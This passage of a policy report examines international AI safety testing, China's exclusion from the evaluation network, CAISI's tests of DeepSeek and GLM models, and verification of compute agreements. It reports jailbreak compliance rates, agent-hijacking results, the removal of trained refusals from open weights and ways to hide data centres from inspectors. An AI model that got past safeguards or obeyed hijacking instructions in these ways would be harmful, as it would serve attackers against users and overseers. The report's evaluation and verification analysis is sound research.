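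At EU leaders' first full discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would require €500 billion or more in investment. The sum covers chip factories and computing capacity as well as advanced models. Most of it is not secured, according to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), which draws on Le Monde and Reuters. The seven gigafactories would need about €30 billion of public and private money, and disagreements between member states over the EU's 2028–2034 budget are delaying them.

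Estimates for narrower plans vary widely too. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that a trade body of mainly American companies put the cost of the EU's sovereign AI plans at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's upper estimate of €18 billion. The trade body's members would lose sales if Europe bought from European suppliers, so they benefit from a high estimate.

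Money would not remove every obstacle. The German advisers counted about 26,000 H100-equivalents in Germany's large data centres in 2025, compared with 1.4 million in the United States, and found that a grid connection can take up to seven years. Dada adds that chips are so scarce that American buyers with confirmed orders get them first.

A few months is also a short time to judge a response that depends on public budgets. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for the end of November, and the leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. European Council President António Costa expects much of the money to come from a competitiveness fund in the next long-term budget, which does not begin until 2028.

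## Evaluation and safety research without China

In June 2026 Europe lost products it was already using. China has lost less by being outside the Network, which publishes most of its work. China also has its own testing bodies, and American testers examine Chinese models without the developers' help.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began with a trial run in October and November 2024. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The Network ran the trial more to learn how to test jointly than to get new results about Llama. The teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to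 Discuss AI Safety* reports that even minor differences in method could affect the scores.

The next exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Many of the questions were designed to elicit help with crime or privacy breaches. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Australia and Japan ran the Mandarin and Japanese questions separately to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

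A third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of private information. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

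Two other models then graded the agents' behaviour. The better grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the worse one on 23% to 41%, usually because the models were more lenient. For example, when agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some of the model graders counted it as a pass. An institute that relied on automatic grading could therefore rate the same agent as much safer than an institute that used human graders would.

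British, EU and Australian testers also gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, although more randomness lowered one model's success rate. Five attempts gave almost as precise a result as ten, which is useful to any tester with a limited budget, including those in China. These results are better evidence about settings and graders than about how much two institutes would disagree over the same model.

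In July 2026 the members turned some of these lessons into guidance. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers to define which ability they want to measure and to check that a benchmark is neither too easy nor likely to have leaked into a model's training data. It recommends scoring every model by the same rules, but allows testers to word the questions differently for each model to find the most it can do. It also recommends comparing automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers.

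The guidance leaves out the harder kinds of testing, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also does not cover how to build new tests, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents. AISI says the members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

### What the members keep to themselves

Besides the guidance, an outsider can read the reports on the joint exercises and download Moonshot and Inspect, testing software developed by the Singaporean and British institutes. Much of the test material came from public datasets, and the translated questions from the second exercise are online.

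*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests that testers who find a way around a model's safeguards should withhold the details from the public but could send them to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members. ISED also wants testers to keep many of their questions private, because developers can train models on published ones. A Chinese institute would probably receive neither the details nor the private questions.

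American policy makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) lists the aims of American participation, including reflecting American values and "counter[ing] authoritarian influence".

It is less clear why China was absent when the Network first met in November 2024. Some Chinese experts attended meetings at the event. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) offers several possible reasons: China had no equivalent institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of setting up an institute and then not being invited.

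### China's counterparts

In February 2025, three months after that meeting, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and saw little sign that it would test models itself. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget.

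Singer and colleagues trace the association to both foreign and domestic causes. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and some Chinese experts then wanted a counterpart. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. That September the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a translation of the association's Chinese name.

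All of this happened before the Network first met without China, so China's absence from that meeting did not start the project. However, several governments had agreed in May 2024 to develop a network, and the hope of joining it may have encouraged the Chinese planners. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, so the association looks more like an attempt to gain membership than a substitute for it.

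The association's members do the testing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Britain's Inspect software. It also cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who saw the laboratory's choice of risks and methods moving closer to American and British practice.

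CAICT runs regular tests with Chinese companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises CAICT's July 2025 results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk, but it anonymises most of its results. Companies around the world use these developers' open-weight models, and foreign users may have no way of knowing which two were rated high-risk.

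In July 2026 CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva that invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues. The initiative is only an invitation so far, but it could duplicate the Network's work if it attracts members.

Chinese testers have borrowed more from the Network's members than the members have visibly borrowed from them. The two sides differ mainly in what they count as a risk. Chinese rules on generative AI mainly require companies to test for politically sensitive content, whereas the Network's exercises have looked at fraud, privacy and hacking. Chinese findings can still be useful abroad. Ding reports that researchers at Peking University found a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree that sent DeepSeek's R1 into reasoning it could not stop, a flaw relevant to anyone who runs the model.

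### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the American institute, published its first major evaluation of Chinese models, comparing three from DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

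CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI has a conflict of interest because its parent department promotes American AI. CAISI's 2026 reports are easier to trust because they give margins of error and include results that favour Chinese models.

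CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI based its estimate on a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

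p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts θ to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June. The model was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, and its overall ability was similar to that of an American model released six months earlier. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

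| Benchmark | Task | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | No | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | Yes | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 39 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | Yes | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
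| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | Yes | 97 | 99 | 100 |

The Chinese models come close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests and fall far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Their training data may have included some of the public questions. But they also do badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so leaked questions can't explain the whole gap. The science and mathematics tests are also now too easy to separate the best models. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick those that made V4 Pro look worst, but outsiders still can't check PortBench.

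### What open weights let testers see

CAISI could test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without the companies' permission by downloading the models' parameters. It ran the models on its own cloud servers, so neither company could alter its model during the test. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its set-up.

CAISI did not test the services that the two companies run for their own customers, which may have extra safeguards, and it could not see how the companies had trained the models. It also did not remove the refusals that developers train into a model, although anyone with the parameters can do so. Its safeguard results therefore show how hard the models are to misuse by prompting alone, and a skilled attacker who removed the refusals would find misuse easier.

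GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known attacks on agents never worked on it, though they had worked on DeepSeek's earlier models. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

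Testers can do less without a model's parameters, as the joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the parameters were due. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in those tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20. Such partial tests might become normal if Chinese developers stopped publishing parameters.

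Testing agreements with American developers give CAISI different advantages. It tested the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the filters around the models switched off, which only the developers could arrange. An agreement also lets testers report a fault before release, while the company can still fix it. By contrast, GLM-5.2 had been public for three weeks when CAISI's report on it appeared. Testing without an agreement can warn defenders, but it usually comes too late to change the model.

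### What Zhipu did about its commitments

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish a framework explaining how they would assess serious risks and respond if a model exceeded their limits. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu to its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying listed companies without a licence.

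AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that other companies' compliance was uneven. The blacklisting is unlikely to be the main reason Zhipu failed to comply, because it came only a month before the deadline and companies not on the list also fell short. It may have removed a reason to catch up afterwards, since Zhipu had lost American suppliers despite signing an international safety agreement.

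It is unclear whether Zhipu has published a framework since then. According to CAISI, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with scores for the model's abilities but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents. The model's refusals and its resistance to known attacks suggest that Zhipu did some safety work, but outsiders had to discover this. Zhipu has also kept growing despite the blacklisting. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022.

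### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then compares four areas of research.

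| Area | Example | Main concern | How hard is it to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend standards to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing time | A rival may misuse it or tamper with it | Harder |
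| Evaluations | Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons | The tests may reveal sensitive knowledge | Harder |

The United States has shared a safety method with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and American officials could explain the early devices without revealing how their weapons worked.

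Some AI safety methods are harder than others to separate from the technology itself. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so sharing an improvement to this method could also help a rival build a better product. Sharing a method for reporting accidents carries much less of this risk.

Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder areas, but the Network's joint exercises so far have been among the safer kinds of evaluation. They mostly used open-weight models and public questions, and the members published the results. A Chinese institute could have taken part in the language tests and learned little beyond what is now public. In return, the members might have learned which models CAICT considers high-risk, if China had agreed to tell them.

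Fear of theft is a weak reason to keep China out of such exercises. China's absence from the Network did not prevent the distillation that American agencies allege, which required only customer accounts. Propaganda is a more reasonable concern, because China could present membership as approval of its AI companies or press for political censorship to count as safety. The most serious harm might be to trust among the current members, who might share less with one another if they had to hide their restricted tests from China.

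They could avoid much of this by inviting China to particular exercises without making it a member. Inviting CnAISDA as a whole would be awkward, because the United States put one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List in March 2025. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear enough to discourage researchers.

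Contact with Chinese researchers continues outside the Network. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Chinese scientists also helped produce the International AI Safety Report.

Governments have done less. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The officials who met in Chengdu in July 2026 discussed distillation, which is as much a commercial dispute as a safety problem.

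## Verifying agreements when some actors stand outside

Tests of a published Chinese model do not reveal how much computing power went into it or what else its developer is training. An agreement limiting AI development would depend on knowing both. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check such an agreement, but most of their methods need the inspected party's help, which a state outside the agreement has no duty to give.

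### What a verifier needs and who must consent

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each party tells the verifier in confidence which large computing clusters it owns and what it has run on them. The verifier must then confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. An outsider declares nothing, so the verifier can only search for undeclared clusters. This is also the hardest task, because a verifier can confirm that a data centre exists by visiting it but cannot visit every place where one might be.

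*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does the same for ways of finding hidden data centres. The table combines the judgements from both papers.

| Evidence | What it can show | Does it work without the consent of the party checked? |
|---|---|---|
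| Declarations of chips and data centres | What the party admits to owning and running | No |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site holds and whether anyone has tampered with them | No |
| Records of training runs | Which computations a cluster performed | No |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, mainly from their cooling equipment | Yes |
| Photographs from aircraft | The same in finer detail | Only with access to the airspace, or in secret |
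| Power use | Large, steady electrical loads | Only with the utility's records, or by spying |
| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips a country imported | Yes, if the sellers cooperate |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Yes, but with unpredictable results |

Training records can contain a developer's most valuable secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how a verifier could check these records without the owner handing them over. The owner keeps the records and sends the verifier only a hash of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The verifier can later pick records at random for the owner to load into a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The computer releases only an answer in an agreed format. The method requires the owner to install monitoring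 equipment and keep cooperating. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get round most such technology until engineers have done much more work on it.

Satellites can observe data centres without the owner's permission, but they miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building with a footprint of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Owners can also hide large sites, for example by building underground and pumping the heat into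 a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Power records are also weak evidence of a data centre, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw about the same power day and night, as data centres do. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent, but only because a government could steal the data from the grid operator.

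The Cold War gives some reason to think agreements can be verified without on-site inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Soviet objections to such inspection held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. But satellites are less useful for monitoring AI because a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has no single obvious purpose and looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

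### Why high coverage may reassure little

Suppose the members of an agreement hold 85% of the world's AI computing power. On the UN panel's figures for the largest machines, an agreement that every state except China had joined in 2025 would have covered about that much. Suppose also that the verifier detects a violation with probability 0.9 inside the agreement and 0.3 outside it. If violations were spread evenly over the world's computing power, the average chance of detection would be

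0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.765 + 0.045 = 0.81

But Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will take the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. A developer who knows where the gap is and can work there faces a detection probability of 0.3. If membership grew to cover 95% of computing power, the average detection probability would rise to 0.87, but this developer would still face 0.3.

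The gap also means that deterring outsiders takes a much larger penalty. If an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator and the chance of detection is p, the violator can expect to lose by cheating only if the penalty exceeds (1 − p) / p. That threshold is 0.11 if the detection probability is 0.9 inside the institutions and 2.33 if it is 0.3 outside, so the penalty outside must be 21 times as large. Members may find such a penalty hard to impose on a state they have already cut off from chips, models and joint research, because they have less left to take away.

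The gap matters only if it contains enough computing power to do what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 29 days, and satellites reliably find only clusters at least ten times that size. The draft agreement therefore requires monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about five years for the same run.

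A company in a member state could also evade the agreement by renting machines in a country that never joined. Baker and colleagues raise this problem about any state that hosts large data centres. Leaving such a state out therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce among its own members.

### Counting chips that an outsider makes at home

Chip sales records are the best outside evidence of how much computing power a country has. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification system would need only a few players to agree. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China, and think about a million chips may remain unaccounted for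 after further tracing. That would put a rough ceiling of a million chips on any hidden cluster.

Customs analysis works less well for a country that makes its own chips. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to defeat it. Suppose an outsider has imported a million chips, a figure that members know to within 5%. The true number lies between 950,000 and 1.05 million. Now suppose the outsider also makes about a million equally powerful chips at home, which members can estimate only to within 50%. Its total could be anything from 1.45 to 2.55 million, a range of 1.1 million chips, compared with 100,000 for imports alone.

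When exclusion pushes an outsider to make its own chips, members find those chips harder to count. Huawei already makes more than a million AI chips a year, although Belfield thought in 2024 that an independent supply was years if not decades away. Members must estimate Huawei's output from factory capacity, memory supplies and leaks.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably. If it falls to a sixth each year, the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same work would take fewer than 300. Scher and colleagues propose slowing this progress by restricting members' research. Outsiders would not be bound by this, and any improvements they published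 would help a violator anywhere manage with fewer chips.

### Racing against a rival that members cannot see

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country six months ahead of its follower. If the leader pauses AI development alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and these help it less as the gap closes. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Members of an agreement who don't know how many chips an outsider has therefore don't know whether a pause would be safe for a year or for a few months. A cautious government would plan for the shorter time and keep developing.

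The time available also shrinks during a pause, because data centres keep growing. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. A pause agreed between the two countries is worth keeping for nearly 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's figures are illustrative, not estimates for real countries, but they suggest why it matters whether a rival admits inspectors, since watching an outsider through satellites and spies probably costs more for the same confidence.

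*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows that learning as much as possible about an excluded rival can backfire on members. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's precaution. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures the hostility between teams.

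The table applies the model to two teams, each equally likely to have any skill from 0 to m. Precaution can't exceed 1.

| What the teams know | Precaution taken by the winner | Risk of disaster if e = 1 and m = 2 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 and m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | m / 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill, c | c / (1 + e) | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | Lead over the rival / e | 42% | 42% |

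When both teams' skills are public, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows, and if the lead is small, it cuts nearly all precautions. Teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, must consider every possible gap, so they gain less from cutting precautions a little further. Danger is generally lowest in that case, but real developers know something about their own abilities, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. They show that learning the rival's skill can raise or lower the risk. With fully hostile teams (e = 1), it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With less hostile teams and a narrower range of skill, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

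If an excluded actor responds by starting its own project, the number of teams rises from two to three. With e = 1, m = 2 and no information, this lowers precaution from 1 to 2/3 and raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 1/3.

The model includes no agreement, so it shows what happens when rivals know each other's strength but have promised nothing. If members learn that an outsider is eight months behind, they have some room for caution, but they lose it if the gap is only two months. Inspections under an agreement serve a different purpose, which is to let members check whether a rival is holding back as it promised. An excluded rival has made no such promise, so members can learn only how strong it is.

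### Nuclear inspections without full membership

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material to keep anyone from secretly diverting it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Several governments accepted inspections while outside the treaty or the agency.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the promise that it would be used peacefully, but did not require inspections, and India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from that reactor. For decades, the IAEA could inspect only the Indian reactors whose foreign suppliers had insisted on it, such as the American-built ones at Tarapur. It could not inspect the many others that India built itself.

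In 2005 the United States offered to resume civil nuclear trade with India. In 2008 the IAEA's board approved a new safeguards agreement with India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule that buyers must place all their nuclear sites under safeguards. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under safeguards by 2014. It kept the other eight and its weapons sites outside safeguards.

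India accepted these terms because it chose which reactors to open, kept its weapons and gained access to foreign uranium when its own was running short. The suppliers gained a large customer and some assurance that their fuel would stay in civil reactors. Critics objected that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs, and the inspectors had no way to prevent that. India opened 14 of its 22 reactors (64%) to inspection, but a state that wants plutonium for weapons will make it in the others. Partial inspection can therefore show a supplier what happened to its own goods without limiting the country's whole programme.

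Brazil and Argentina also refused to join the treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. Both built plants to enrich uranium without inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilian governments replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. They then signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. Both countries accepted inspection several years before they joined the treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

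Both countries could accept the inspections because they were reciprocal, so neither had to open a site to a rival that kept its own closed. It also helped that the two were at a similar technical level and that their new civilian leaders wanted control over programmes the armed forces had run. Secrecy remained a problem. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its uranium-enrichment centrifuges, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA then agreed that Brazil would keep part of the equipment covered while inspectors checked what went in and out.

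Inspections can continue after a government is expelled from the body that runs them, as they did in Taiwan. Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In December 1971 it lost its seat at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), when the agency's board recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Inspections continued under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA that took effect the same month. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and for protection against Beijing. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement, which does not require the agency to treat Taiwan as a state.

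The inspections did not stop Taiwan from trying to develop a bomb. In January 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work, and the United States pressured Taiwan into shutting down its main research reactor. The United States needed an informant as well as inspectors, and it had enough influence over Taiwan to act on what it learned.

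These governments accepted inspections because they got something in return or because refusing would have done them too much harm. Even among members, the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce its findings alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI agency would face the same limit.

### What AI proposals offer non-members

Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty that begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. Only members could own or run AI chips that might contribute to a superintelligent system, and they would direct most of their export controls and other efforts to stop the technology's spread at states outside the coalition. If those measures failed, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues explicitly reject the tolerance shown to India. In their commentary,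 they note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argue that a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

They want to cover every state because they think a pause only lasts until the next developer catches up. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years. If that is right, any agreement would have to include China, while a small state without data centres could stay outside for some time at little risk.

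In 2024, Belfield proposed an international AI agency of American allies that would set safety standards and inspect data centres. Members would export the best chips only to states that took part and complied. Belfield expects China to stay out because of American fear of spying and Chinese anger over export controls. Such an agency could reassure allies about one another but would provide little information about China, the rival they worry about most.

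Most other proposals focus less on outsiders. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites, but only three would control exports of AI chips. Only the one by Scher and colleagues would restrict non-members' use of rented machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that members keep a common list of countries that need an international licence to buy chips. It warns that this system would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

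The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence. The plan seeks declarations and monitoring for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Even that would leave some 200,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unmonitored, although a violator would have to gather enough of them under one owner. Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. The nuclear cases support this, since fuel, reciprocity or American protection kept each arrangement going.

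An arrangement like India's would let a non-member buy chips for particular data centres if it opened those centres to inspection. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion, arguing that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead let non-members rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor them, unless members chose to forbid that too. Under either approach, members would see more of what the outsider does than under a complete ban, but nothing of what it does on chips outside the arrangement.

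The American and Chinese governments could also inspect each other's largest data centres without China joining the Network or the United States joining WAICO. Brazil and Argentina inspected each other's nuclear facilities in a similar way before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China are less evenly matched than Brazil and Argentina were, and their companies have more commercial secrets to protect. China, which has fewer chips, might also fear that an accurate count would expose its weakness.

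Taiwan's nuclear agreement may be the most useful model, because any system for tracking new chips would need inspectors in TSMC's factories there. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and Beijing would oppose giving it one in an AI agency. A similar agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency would allow inspections without giving Taiwan a seat. Beijing would have a reason to tolerate this, since most of the chips the inspectors counted would be going to American companies.

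## Rules, standards and rival organisations

A government that can't inspect a rival's data centres may still hope that the rival follows common rules. AI has few binding international rules, but researchers and companies share many looser ones, such as technical standards, testing guidance and the policies of scientific conferences. Most of these are voluntary, so they work only if outsiders are willing to adopt them.

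### How exclusion can weaken common rules

A state that had no part in writing a rule may think the rule serves only the states that did. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, argues that rich countries' AI bodies concentrate on the risks of frontier systems, while many developing countries first want the means to build and use any system at all. Xiong supports WAICO, but other evidence is consistent with this argument. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, organisers asked governments, companies and civil society groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, and that most of the others put safety first.

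Exclusion also gives an outsider a reason to write its own rules. Political scientists call it competitive regime creation when dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) interpret WAICO this way. A dissatisfied member of an existing body can argue for changes from inside, which is easier than building a new institution.

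Once two sets of rules exist, undecided states may choose the less demanding one, or threaten to choose it to win concessions from the other side. The sponsors of each set, competing for members, then have a reason to demand less of them.

A small group can agree faster and on stricter terms than a large one. Suppose a strict rule needs every state's consent, and each state has an independent 95% chance of consenting. Ten states, the size of the Network, would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of adopting the rule. The chance falls to 14% for 38 states, the size of WAICO, and to nearly zero for all 193 UN members. The real differences are smaller because states influence one another and many organisations decide by vote, but larger groups are still less likely to agree.

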